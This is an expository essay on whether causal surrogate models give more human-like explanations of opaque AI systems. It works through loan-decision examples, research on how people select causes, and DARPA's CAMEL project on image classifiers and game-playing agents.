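# Causal Models Built to Explain Opaque AI Systems, and Whether Their Explanations Are More Human-Like

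## Opaque models, causal models and what makes an explanation human-like

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how to show people why an AI system produced a given output. Much of the work concerns opaque models, which are learned systems, such as neural networks, whose workings a person cannot follow by inspecting them. Some researchers propose building a second model, one of causes and effects, and using it to answer questions about what the opaque model does. The usual reason, given in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), is that people understand the world and explain events through cause and effect, so a system that explains itself to people should probably copy how people explain. Whether such explanations are more human-like depends on what the causal model describes and on what "human-like" means.

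### One refused loan

Suppose a bank's opaque model turns down a loan applicant, and she asks why. The Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, ruled on a similar question in a case described in its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that handing over an algorithm does not explain the decision well enough. It suggested that the company could instead tell the customer how much the result would have changed with different personal data.

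A popular kind of answer is a list of feature weights, one number for each input. A small example from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, makes it possible to check what such a list contains. Their bank looks at annual salary and bank balance, and computes

score = salary + 5 × balance − $225,000

It grants the loan if the score is positive. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, so her score is −25,000 and the bank refuses. A real opaque model has many more inputs and can't be written as a one-line rule. This example uses a short rule to keep the arithmetic easy to follow.

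Many feature weights are Shapley values, which come from a game theory method for dividing a payoff among players, used here to divide a prediction among inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) show in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that for a simple additive rule like this one, a common version of the Shapley value is the input's coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value. If the average applicant earns $80,000 and has $35,000 in the bank, salary gets a weight of −5,000 and balance a weight of −50,000. Together they account for the whole gap between her score and the average applicant's score of +30,000.

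So she learns that her balance accounts for most of why she did worse than an average applicant, but not what would have got her the loan, or whether a higher salary would also have raised her balance. Giving each input a single number has another problem, which Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) illustrate in *Explaining Explanations in AI* with the example of identifying a creature from its legs and wings. If it has six legs and four wings, people will take it for a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that lost one, and if it has two, it may be a fly. It could be a spider only if it has no wings and also eight legs. The importance of wings depends on how many wings change and on the number of legs, so no single weight for "wings" can express it.

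### Observing a value and setting it

A structural causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each that says how its causes fix its value. Karimi and colleagues' loan example has three variables:

- salary = *U*₁
- balance = 0.3 × salary + *U*₂
- decision = approve if salary + 5 × balance − $225,000 is above zero

*U*₁ and *U*₂ stand for everything outside the model, such as the applicant's profession or an inheritance. The second equation reflects the assumption that people in this example save 30% of their salary. The model can be drawn as a causal graph, in which an arrow from A to B means that changing A can change B. Here, arrows run from salary to both balance and the decision, and from balance to the decision.

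An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside the model. That value replaces the variable's own equation, and the other equations stay the same. Setting the salary therefore changes the balance, but setting the balance doesn't change the salary, because no arrow leads from the balance to the salary.

A counterfactual is a statement of what would have happened had something been different, and the model can compute one for this particular applicant. It first infers her background conditions from what actually happened. Since 30% of $75,000 is $22,500 and she has $25,000, her *U*₂ is $2,500. It then sets her salary to $85,000, for example, and solves the equations again with the same *U*₂. Her balance comes out at $28,000 and her score at exactly zero, so a salary just above $85,000 would have been enough. A method that changes one input and holds the rest fixed would give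 $100,000, and Karimi and colleagues object that such advice can require far more effort than the applicant needs to make.

The difference between observing a variable and setting it matters most when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two variables vary together although neither affects the other. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) adds to the loan example that customers with savings above $1 million take out a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box gets a loan, because savings that large put the score far above zero. A learned model could treat the box as a guarantee of approval, and its predictions would be correct for every customer in its data. But if the refused applicant rents a box, her savings are still $25,000 and her score is still −25,000, so she still gets no loan under the bank's rule. Because savings are the confounder, observing that a customer has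 a box is good evidence of approval, but giving a customer a box does not change the bank's decision.

Beckers also points out that a correct causal explanation can mislead if it omits which variables must be left alone. In his version of the example, an income of $50,000 and an initial deposit of $25,000 are enough for approval because together they produce savings of $40,000. An applicant who hears only about income and deposit might conclude that savings do not matter, spend $20,000 of them, and be refused. He proposes that each explanation name the variables that must be left alone for it to hold.

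### What a causal surrogate describes

A causal surrogate is a separate causal model used to explain an opaque model's behaviour. Researchers choose variables that people understand, record what the opaque model does across many cases, then draw or learn the arrows between the variables and fit the equations. Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, do this for classifiers that take in raw images. Their variables are features such as a curved beak, and their graph separates features that affect the classifier's output from features that are only correlated with it. They acknowledge that the graph is a deliberately coarse approximation, because the classifier computes its answer from pixels.

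Fidelity is how closely an explanation or surrogate matches what the opaque model does. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines it precisely for models that output probabilities. If *f*(*x*) is the opaque model's output for input *x* and *g*(*x*) is the surrogate's, the loss of fidelity is the average of (*g*(*x*) − *f*(*x*))² over a stated population of inputs. This average can change greatly with the population, so a fidelity score means little unless the population is given. For example, a surrogate for the loan model that uses the rule "approve if the balance is above $30,000" agrees with the bank on every applicant who earns exactly $75,000. But it would refuse an applicant who earns $125,000 and has $22,000 in the bank, whom the bank approves.

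A surrogate may describe the world the system acts in, the system's behaviour from input to output, or the system's internal computation. Madumal and colleagues model the world, using equations that approximate how an agent's actions change the game it is playing. Sani and colleagues model behaviour. Work on causal abstraction, as set out in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023), looks for a simple causal model that faithfully simplifies what happens inside a network. The loan graph mixes two of these, since its arrow from salary to balance describes how people save and its arrows into the decision describe the bank's model.

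An explanation can accurately describe a model's behaviour and still be wrong about the world. Weld and Bansal, in *Intelligible Artificial Intelligence*, describe a model that predicted patients' risk of dying from pneumonia and gave people with asthma a lower risk. Physicians know that asthma raises the danger, but the patients with asthma in the data had done well because they were already getting prompt and aggressive treatment. "Asthma lowered the prediction" is a true account of the model, but it would be dangerous to treat it as a medical fact. Someone who relied on the correct medical view, that asthma raises the risk, would also guess the model's output wrong.

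In lending, *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the similar example of an applicant who raises her credit score by opening dummy credit card accounts but is no more likely to repay. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) describes advice of this sort as a recommendation to fool the predictor. The loan case can be confusing because the bank's model is itself part of the world. As *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) rightly points out, the model does determine who gets a loan, so an account of the model explains that event, but it does not explain who pays the money back.

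Neither target is correct for every purpose, and experiments by Chen and colleagues support each in a different setting. They compared Shapley values that reflect only the inputs a model uses with a version that spreads credit across correlated inputs. The second version can give credit to a variable the model doesn't use, as it did with body mass index in a mortality model trained without it. On data from a lending site, they reset each applicant's inputs to the average in order of importance, and following the first version's ranking lowered the predicted risk of default much faster. An applicant dealing with a particular lender therefore needs the first kind of explanation. In a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version found more of the true 40, which is what a biologist looking for genes to test needs.

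A surrogate can also match a model closely and still predict real outcomes less accurately than the model does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs and fitted a linear surrogate to the network's outputs. The surrogate accounted for 92% of the variation in the network's predictions, but only 67% of the variation in actual costs. A linear model fitted directly to the data accounted for 78% of the variation in costs, and the network accounted for 87%. The network's advantage came from the part of its predictions that the surrogate missed.

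A model's outputs also do not always show how it computes them. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers as points on a helix, and propose that the models add by manipulating it. Someone who thought the models added column by column and carried the one, as children learn to, would predict the correct sums but be wrong about how the models reach them. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) describes two small networks, one with internal loops and one a plain chain, that give identical outputs for every input at a chosen delay. No number of trials from the outside can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit does so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

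Examining a network's internals does not always identify a single algorithm. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports perfect implementations of two different candidate algorithms inside a tiny network trained on the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A causal surrogate meant to show how a network "really" computes something therefore has to meet a much higher standard than one meant to predict its outputs.

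### Three meanings of "human-like"

Researchers often call an explanation plausible when it seems convincing or close to human reasoning. According to *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), most studies measure plausibility either by asking people to rate the explanation or by comparing it with one a person wrote. These methods measure different things, and neither shows whether the explanation helped anyone understand the system.

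In the sense of resemblance, an explanation is human-like if it cites the causes people would cite. People select a few causes from many, so a loan officer would probably tell the applicant that her savings were too low and leave out most of the other factors in the decision. The claim to test is that explanations from a causal surrogate match people's choice of causes more closely than feature weights and other methods do. This is hard to test because people disagree. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of hate speech, where annotators may label the same post differently and offer different reasons, so a single human answer makes a poor standard. A more serious problem is that people tend to cite the causes that would have influenced their own judgment. A doctor asked to explain the pneumonia prediction for a patient with asthma would not guess that asthma had lowered it, so an explanation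 that matched the doctor's would be wrong about the model.

In the second sense, approval, an explanation is human-like if people rate it as highly as explanations written by other people. The claim that causal models give more human-like explanations then becomes a prediction about scores for clarity, satisfaction or trust. These scores are easy to collect but also easy to misread. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations of their own answers persuasive even when the answers were wrong, and they warn that a layperson may be impressed by technical terms where a doctor would spot the faulty reasoning. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) argues more generally that an explanation can be fluent and persuasive and still miss the computations that produced the output.

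Correct understanding is the most demanding sense and the most useful to the refused applicant. In this sense, the claim is that people who have seen explanations from a causal surrogate know better what the system will do. Researchers can check this with a prediction test, which asks those people what the system will do in new cases. Weld and Bansal's definition of an interpretable model relies on the same ability, because it requires that a person can say how changing one input will change the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version for language models, called "counterfactual simulatability". A good score on such a test is evidence that people understand the system's behaviour. It does not show whether they have the right idea of its internals, as with the column addition, or of the world. Someone can predict every output of the pneumonia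 model and still hold a false belief about asthma.

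## The argument from how people choose causes

An applicant who asks why a bank turned her down expects to hear one or two reasons, not an inventory of everything its model took into account. The case for causal surrogates starts from this habit. Its best-known source is Miller's survey of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), which describes human explanations as causal, selective and contrastive, meaning that they answer "why this rather than that?" The argument has five premises:

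1. People explain events by citing causes.
2. They select a few causes by comparing what happened with what could have happened instead.
3. A causal model can compute such comparisons, and a score based on correlations cannot.
4. Explanations computed in this way will therefore be closer to the ones people give.
5. People understand an explanation better the closer it is to one a person would give.

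### Reasons that are not causes

Some good explanations do not cite causes in the usual sense. "To protect themselves against default" is a good answer to the question of why banks want guarantors, and it cites a purpose. Other explanations cite formal facts. Under the rule in the first loan example, a higher balance can never hurt an applicant, because the rule adds five times the balance to her score. That is a fact about the arithmetic, which no event caused. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, accept logical and mathematical explanations as scientific alongside empirical ones.

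A causal model can still partly account for purposes. In *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, Quillien and Lucas (2023) draw on work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo to discuss a boy who breaks a vase by kicking a ball. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim had the vase stood slightly further to the left, whereas if he broke it by accident, the same change might have saved it. The intention makes the link between the kick and the breakage more dependable, which could be why people are readier to call an intended action a cause. But a surrogate can only use this idea if it has a variable for the goal. Leaving goals out could make its explanations less human-like, since people favour purposes when they explain what cars do.

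### From many causes to one

Judging that something is a cause is different from naming it as *the* cause. The second judgement is called causal selection, in which people pick the few causes worth mentioning from the many that contributed. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward, a philosopher who analyses causes in terms of interventions, gives the example of a lit match that sets fire to dry leaves. The fire needed both, but people name the match. Woodward argues that people making the two judgements are answering different questions about what would happen if someone intervened.

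The best-known formal definitions mostly concern which causes qualify. The first part of Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005) defines an actual cause using a structural causal model. Roughly, one event caused another if both happened and the second would not have happened without the first, perhaps with some other variables set to particular values. The second part defines an explanation relative to what the listener knows. For a listener who accepts that the event happened, an explanation is a fact she does not already know that would be a cause of the event in every situation she considers possible where the fact holds. It must also include nothing superfluous. The psychologist Denis Hilton had also stressed the listener in 1990, when he described causal explanation as a form of conversation.

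Suppose a second bank's model uses only two independent facts about an applicant: whether she has a clean repayment record, as 90% of applicants do, and whether she has a guarantor (someone who promises to pay if she can't), as 10% do. Either is enough to get the loan, and one applicant has both. For a friend who knows this rule but has heard only that she got the loan, "she has a clean record" and "she has a guarantor" both meet Halpern and Pearl's definition. A system meant to sound like a person needs another rule for choosing between them.

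Psychologists have found that these choices depend on what is normal. When an outcome requires two conditions together, people tend to name the unusual one, such as lightning rather than dry leaves. When either condition would have been enough, they tend to name the common one. Social rules can affect the choice much as frequency does. In an experiment Woodward describes, a secretary runs out of pens after a faculty member and a member of staff each take one, although only staff are allowed to. People blame the shortage more on the faculty member.

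Woodward considers a practical reason for this pattern, that people name the factor it would be most useful to change. If the second bank required both conditions, an applicant would probably have a clean record already, so she should look for a guarantor. If either condition were enough, someone who wanted to prevent approvals would stop far more of them by removing clean records than by removing guarantors.

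### The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien and Lucas turn this pattern into a calculation. Their counterfactual effect size model assumes that people imagine many alternative versions of what happened and judge how strongly each condition affects the outcome across them. The imagined versions are a compromise between what actually happened and what usually happens. For each condition, the chance that it takes a given value in an imagined version is

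*s* × (1 if it actually had that value, otherwise 0) + (1 − *s*) × its usual probability

The number *s*, called stability, ranges from 0, where people ignore the actual case and imagine ordinary ones, to 1, where they only imagine the actual case again. For each imagined case, the model calculates how much the outcome would change if someone intervened on the condition. It averages these changes and multiplies the average by the ratio of the condition's standard deviation to the outcome's. If nothing confounds the condition and the outcome, the result equals the correlation between them.

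The calculation is simplest with *s* at zero. Suppose first that the second bank requires both conditions. A clean record then makes a difference only to applicants with a guarantor, so its average effect is 0.1. A guarantor makes a difference only to applicants with a clean record, so its average effect is 0.9. The standard deviation of each condition is √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The bank approves 9% of applicants, so the outcome's standard deviation is √(0.09 × 0.91), or about 0.286. Multiplying each average effect by 0.3/0.286 gives about 0.10 for the clean record and 0.94 for the guarantor, so the model selects the guarantor as the cause.

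If either condition is enough for approval, a clean record matters only to the 90% of applicants without a guarantor, and a guarantor matters only to the 10% without a clean record. The bank now approves 91% of applicants, so the standard deviations are the same as before, and the two results swap.

The numbers swap exactly only when *s* is zero. Quillien and Lucas found that a value of 0.73 fitted their experiments best. For an applicant who has both conditions, that value raises the chance of a clean record in an imagined version to 0.973 and the chance of a guarantor to 0.757. The two rules still rank the conditions in opposite orders, but the numbers are no longer exactly swapped. The table also gives each condition's Shapley value, the kind of feature weight used in the first loan example.

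| Bank's rule | Condition | Effect size, *s* = 0 | Effect size, *s* = 0.73 | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both required | Clean record | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.055 |
| Both required | Guarantor | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.855 |
| Either enough | Clean record | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.045 |
| Either enough | Guarantor | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.045 |

### How well the model fits people's judgements

Quillien and Lucas first reanalysed data from nine earlier studies. In one, people rated how much each state that Joe Biden won had caused his victory in the 2020 presential election. The model fitted the data well, but so did the same model with *s* set to zero and a model by Icard and colleagues, which scores each cause by a weighted mixture of how necessary and how sufficient it was for the outcome. Quillien and Lucas therefore designed new games of chance for which the models make different predictions.

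In one game, a player draws a ball from each of four urns and wins by drawing at least three coloured balls. Two urns contain mostly coloured balls and two contain mostly black ones. The 37 participants saw someone draw four coloured balls, so no single draw was necessary for the win. Icard's model predicts that people will favour the likely draws as causes, while the effect size model predicts that they will favour the unlikely ones. On a nine-point scale, participants rated the unlikely draws 6.45 on average and the likely ones 5.35.

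Another game had three urns, in which 5%, 50% and 95% of the balls were coloured, and the player needed at least two coloured balls to win. When the player drew a coloured ball from all three, people rated the 50% urn highest, at 6.52, against 5.52 for the 5% urn and 5.12 for the 95% urn. A second group saw the player win despite drawing a black ball from the 95% urn, and they rated the 5% urn at 7.65 and the 50% urn at 6.36. Both groups had the same rules and odds, so this reversal, which a model with *s* at zero cannot produce, is good evidence that people start from what actually happened.

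The most direct evidence that people consider alternatives comes from a pinball game. The top flipper sent the ball to one side, where a second flipper directed it into a winning bucket. A third flipper, on the other side, never touched the ball. People gave the top flipper's direction a rating of 7.11 when the third flipper pointed away from a bucket, but only 4.95 when it pointed towards one, so that the player would have won either way. An account of causation based only on physical contact can't explain this difference. Gerstenberg's *Counterfactual Simulation in Causal Cognition* applies a similar idea to colliding balls and to people's actions, with people using intuitive physics or intuitive psychology to imagine the alternatives. In an earlier eye-tracking experiment, Gerstenberg and colleagues found that people judging a collision also looked along the path a ball would have taken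 without it.

The particular formula is less well supported than the general idea. In a fourth game, Icard's model matched the average ratings better, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80, though there were only five averages to match. Woodward also thinks a simpler rule explains the three-urn results. People might first find the most probable winning combination among those that occurred and then name its less likely member. When all three balls are coloured, that combination is the 50% and 95% urns, so people name the 50% urn. When the 95% urn gives a black ball, only the 5% and 50% urns remain, so people name the 5% urn. This rule needs no stability parameter, although Woodward does not apply it to the pinball game.

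Woodward describes another result that doesn't fit several theories well. Gerstenberg and Icard showed people animations in which a ball went through a gate only if two other balls both got past blockers. When the blockers stopped both balls, people were equally likely to cite either one as the cause, regardless of how often each usually got through. Under the effect size model, people should favour the ball that is usually blocked, because either blockage was enough to prevent the outcome and the arithmetic is the same as in the lower half of the table.

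*Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, by Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, tested the effect size model on a harder problem than urns. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another. The links were probabilistic, and one hormone acted on the final one only through another. The model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average judgements of which hormone was responsible. The average correlation for individual students was 0.73, and the model gave too little credit to the more distant cause in mice that had all four hormones. Students also varied widely in how much weight they gave to the actual case, so a system that uses one value of *s* for everyone imitates an average person, and many users will choose differently.

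### When the comparison needs a causal graph

These experiments support the idea that people select causes by comparing alternatives, but they do not show that a machine needs a causal surrogate to do the same. In the second bank's case, the conditions are independent and nothing confounds them with the outcome, so the effect sizes for *s* = 0 are ordinary correlations. The bank could calculate them from its records of past applicants without building a causal model.

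A Shapley value also matches people's choices in only one of the two cases. It measures how much learning an input changes the expected outcome, averaged over every order in which someone could learn the inputs. If the bank requires both conditions, learning about the guarantor first raises the chance of approval from 0.09 to 0.9, and learning about it second raises it from 0.1 to 1. The average increase is 0.855, compared with 0.055 for the clean record, so the Shapley value is higher for the cause people would pick. When either condition is enough, both get 0.045, so the Shapley value doesn't reproduce people's preference for the common condition. An experiment in which every outcome required several conditions together could therefore make feature weights look more human-like than they are.

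Correlations in past records are not enough to compare alternatives close to the actual case, but someone who can run the opaque model can compare them by changing the applicant's details and running it again. This also shows that the safety deposit box, which is correlated with approval in the records, has no effect on the bank's decision. A causal graph is necessary when the inputs affect each other. In the first loan example, a higher salary also raises the balance, so an imagined applicant with a higher salary and an unchanged balance may be unrealistic. The same problem arises for a system that acts over time, because each action changes the situations it meets later. Researchers who applied the effect size model to a self-driving car handled this by simulating the traffic.

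### The 2026 dispute over causality

*Position* (Karimi, 2026), whose subtitle calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", makes a much stronger claim for causal models. Karimi argues that researchers disagree about explanations because they have neglected the one thing that could settle which are correct, the true causal model of the system concerned. The paper lists six questions that explanations try to answer, including what generated the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why a decision would have been different with different inputs. It then proves that the true structural causal model is sufficient to answer all six correctly, and that any model that differs from it will get at least one wrong.

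The theorems are correct but depend heavily on their definitions. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches what the true causal model predicts, so the first theorem follows almost directly from the definition. The second assumes that any two different causal models can be distinguished by their answers to the six questions. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares the true model to the best possible classifier, which researchers use as a standard even though they can rarely obtain it. Still, an applicant usually asks only one question, and an incorrect causal model might give the right answer to it. The theorems also concern whether an explanation is true, so they don't support the idea that causal explanations sound more human.

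Afroogh and colleagues doubt that explainable AI can deliver what it promises. They agree that popular feature weights don't distinguish correlation from causation. But they argue that any causal claim needs assumptions about confounders, the type of model and measurement, as well as real experiments or something close to them. In deep learning with very many variables, these conditions are "often nontrivial to meet". They conclude that causal methods raise the standard for explanations but don't resolve their doubts about explainable AI. For most users, they would rather have experts test and certify a system's outputs. They compare this to acetaminophen, which doctors have long prescribed without fully understanding how it works.

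The two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and Karimi is an author of both. Karimi's paper accepts that the true causal model is rarely available, and that reducing explanation to finding it swaps one hard problem for another. Different causal graphs can fit the same observations even with unlimited data, and unmeasured confounders can make a graph show causal links that don't exist. The papers disagree mainly about where to put the effort, with Karimi recommending approximate causal models that users help to correct and the larger group giving priority to checking outputs.

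These objections are most damaging when the surrogate models the world from past records, such as records of who repays loans, because nobody can rerun applicants' lives. The bank's own model is easier to study, since a researcher can change an input and observe the result as often as necessary. Karimi points out that a neural network's computation graph, the full record of which operations feed into which, is already a complete causal model of the network. But the graph has billions of parts, and someone has to group them into a few variables that people recognise, which brings the assumptions back. Changing only the curve of a bird's beak in a photograph, for example, is much harder than changing a number on a loan application.

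### What makes a computed explanation sound human

Recognisable variables could account for most of the resemblance to human explanations. Karimi notes that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help people until someone translated it into familiar concepts. Once a researcher has chosen variables such as "curved beak" or "guarantor", almost any method that uses them will produce sentences a person might say. Comparing a causal surrogate that uses named concepts with a heat map of pixels would therefore test the effect of the vocabulary as well as that of the causal graph.

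The selection rule creates a similar difficulty because the effect size model needs the frequency of each condition, which a graph's arrows don't contain. To reproduce the results of the pen experiment, where people responded to what each person was allowed to do, the model would need that information too. Selection also makes explanations shorter. *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations* (Dai, 2025) reports six experiments on choosing between causal explanations. People preferred explanations that cited something controllable, such as a treatable disease, but they chose a simple explanation without a controllable cause over a complex one that had one. If a causal system names one cause and its rival lists ten feature weights, people might prefer the causal system just because its explanation is simpler. A fair comparison would apply the same selection rule to both.

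Structural causal models also express some human explanations badly. People reason about objects and forces, and ask questions such as what would have happened if a reasonable person had acted differently. Karimi raises this objection to his own position and suggests adding more abstract layers to causal models, but acknowledges that critics may want different tools. The urn experiments can't settle the matter, because participants only had to rate causes from a complete list, whereas someone explaining an opaque model must first decide what the possible causes are.

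### Whether resemblance helps people understand

Choosing causes as people do arguably makes an explanation more informative. Suppose the second bank requires both conditions, and someone who hears "because she had a guarantor" uses this as a rule to predict other decisions. They will be wrong only about the 1% of applicants who have a guarantor but not a clean record. If they had heard "because she had a clean record", they would be wrong about the 81% who have a clean record but no guarantor. When either condition is enough, the two error rates are swapped. In this example, the cause that people tend to name also predicts the bank's decisions far better.

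This benefit has limits. All the errors fall on applicants with a guarantor and a poor record, for whom the prediction will always be wrong. More importantly, the benefit depends on choosing among the causes that operate in the bank's model. A doctor explaining the pneumonia prediction would go wrong by choosing a cause that the pneumonia model does not use.

Afroogh and colleagues cite two findings which suggest that people may not notice when an explanation is uninformative. In one study, people trusted placebo explanations, which contained no useful information, about as much as genuine ones. In another, 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure with help from an AI system. When the system was biased and explained its predictions, the clinicians' accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias. Neither study tested causal surrogates,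 so a surrogate with high fidelity might do better. But Afroogh and colleagues also describe people's tendency to assume that a model relied on whatever feature they would have considered important themselves. Users have little reason to check an explanation that matches the one they would have given.

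## Causal models fitted to image classifiers

In May 2017 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a four-year programme on explainable AI. It aimed to help people who depend on AI systems, such as intelligence analysts and operators of autonomous vehicles, understand those systems and trust them to the right degree. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe eleven teams that built explainable systems and another that studied the psychology of explanation. The programme judged explanations by whether users found them satisfying, could predict what the system would do, performed their own task better, and knew when to rely on the system. It therefore measured users' approval of an explanation separately from whether they understood the system correctly.

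One team, led by the company Charles River Analytics, based its explanations on causality in a project called Causal Models to Explain Learning (CAMEL). Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, summarises the plan as experimenting on the learned model "as a grey box" and building a causal model from the results. The model is a grey box because researchers can access its internals but can't follow everything that happens there.

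*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) explains why CAMEL needed a separate model. If a vision system fails to detect a pedestrian, a helpful explanation might be that it would have detected her in brighter clothes. But the system takes in pixels and has no clothing input that someone could change before running it again. The team therefore built causal surrogates whose variables describe things people talk about.

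### From a network's activations to a causal model

Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, worked with networks that detect pedestrians or identify birds in photographs. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers, each of which produces a large set of numbers called activations. Like Karimi later, they accept that the network is already a causal model of itself, but not one in terms that people understand. Their method has four steps:

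1. **Compress the activations.** At three or four depths in the network, they insert an autoencoder, a small network that squeezes its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Each code is a set of small images that show where in the photograph some feature appears.
2. **Intervene on the codes.** They run many photographs through the network and blank out each code image at random, with a probability of 0.1. They record what happens to the later codes and to the output.
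3. **Fit a causal model.** They average each code image into a single number and sort the numbers into two bins. They then fit a causal graph in which the codes at each depth depend only on those at the depth before.
4. **Query the model.** They calculate how much each code affects the output and rank the codes.

The first step determines how faithful and how readable the codes are. Let *a* be the activations at one layer, *c* the part of the autoencoder that compresses them, *d* the part that rebuilds them, and *r* the rest of the network. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

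- the shallow loss, which is the absolute difference between *d*(*c*(*a*)) and *a*
- the deep loss, which measures how far the output probabilities *r*(*d*(*c*(*a*))) are from the original ones, *r*(*a*)
- the interpretability loss, which favours codes that are mostly blank, smooth and independent of each other

The deep loss has by far the largest weight, so the rebuilt activations can differ from the originals as long as the output stays nearly the same. This leaves some freedom to find codes that people can read. Harradon and colleagues adjusted the weights by factors of ten until the output "seemed reasonable".

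They blank out codes instead of individual neurons because neurons' activations are strongly correlated, so changing one alone could produce a combination that no photograph would cause. They expect the autoencoder to restore the usual correlations when it rebuilds the activations, but they don't report checking that it does.

For the query, they define the effect of setting a code to the value *x* on an output *y* as

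effect = *P*(*y* | do(*x*), evidence) − *P*(*y* | evidence)

Here, do(*x*) means setting the code to *x*, and the evidence is everything known about the photograph except what the code influences. The expected causal effect averages the effect over the values the code might have. In one network trained to detect pedestrians, a code that seemed to trace a person's outline had an expected effect of 0.097 across the dataset and 0.13 in one photograph, where setting the code to its actual value made the output about 13 percentage points more likely than not intervening. A code that seemed to respond to feet had an effect of only 0.0007, so the network probably doesn't rely much on feet.

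People chose the names "outline" and "feet". The system gives its codes labels like "level3_feat3" and shows each code beside photographs in which it looks similar, and the viewer decides what the photographs have in common. Viewers could disagree, and a code could respond to something that has no ordinary name. The paper does not describe the code with the largest effect, 0.175.

The deep loss ties the codes to the network's output, but the causal model fitted to them uses a much cruder version of the codes. Averaging a code image discards the position of the feature, and sorting the averages into two bins discards most of the remaining information. Harradon and colleagues do not report how often the causal model's predictions agree with the network's, so its fidelity to the network is unknown.

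They didn't test the explanations on people, but the CAMEL team later did. Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface*, asked 22 people to work with a pedestrian classifier. CAMEL's explanations increased their trust in and acceptance of the system, but did not help them predict its output.

### Game-playing agents

The CAMEL team also tried to explain agents that learn by trial and error which actions earn rewards. Their first agent played Amidar, an arcade game in which the player colours in a grid of paths while dodging enemies. The agent usually finished most of the first level, and it seemed cunning because it sometimes moved towards an enemy and turned aside at the last moment. The team hoped for explanations such as "it went west to avoid the enemy, and without the enemy it would have kept going".

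The agent's responses to imagined situations followed no consistent pattern, and the researchers eventually suspected that the problem was the agent, not their method. They removed enemies, coloured in some of the paths beforehand, or moved the player to another part of the board. The agent's score fell sharply each time, even though a board with fewer enemies should be easier. It had memorised good moves for familiar situations and had not learned a general rule about enemies. A person would have said "It was avoiding the enemy", which would have been false. The researchers discovered the memorisation by intervening on the game, without needing a causal graph.

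Druce, Harradon and Tittle (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Increasing User Trust in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to show users how brittle such agents were. Their interface plotted how far off the agent's estimate of its future score was and how different the current situation was from anything in its training. It also showed how well the agent would have played after small changes to the board. Users saw the results of these interventions, but not explanations from a causal surrogate.

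Eighteen people watched three agents play, some with these explanations and some without. They answered questionnaires about trust and acceptance on a five-point scale, and predicted from 36 still frames how well the agents would do. Average trust was 3.32 with explanations and 2.60 without, and average acceptance was 4.02 with them and 2.67 without. The paper's abstract calls both increases statistically significant, but its results section gives a p-value of 0.058 for trust, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. That p-value matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.12. Predictions were only slightly better with explanations, and Druce and colleagues call this result inconclusive.

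The difference in acceptance was significant, but it is also weak evidence. The questionnaire asked whether the interface would help someone understand how the agent performs in different conditions, and people whose interface contained no explanations had good reason to say no. Since the agents were so brittle, more trust was not obviously the right response. A useful explanation would have raised trust where an agent played well and lowered it where it played badly.

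CAMEL's final study used the strategy game StarCraft II, as did Madumal and colleagues. Players defended a base with soldiers and could let an AI control some of them. People defined the causal surrogate's variables, such as the number of enemies in the top half of the map. XAITK's *Counterfactual Explanations for Enhancing Human-Machine Teaming*, a page in a software toolkit, reports that the surrogate was over 99% accurate on data it had not learned from. The data came from several hundred recorded games, so the figure may not hold if players create unfamiliar situations.

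The researchers deliberately gave the AI faults. One fault made the AI's soldiers walk towards the enemies without attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of soldiers. The AI performed badly in about a third of the enemy waves. Because the researchers knew the true cause of each failure, they could check whether players had learned it.

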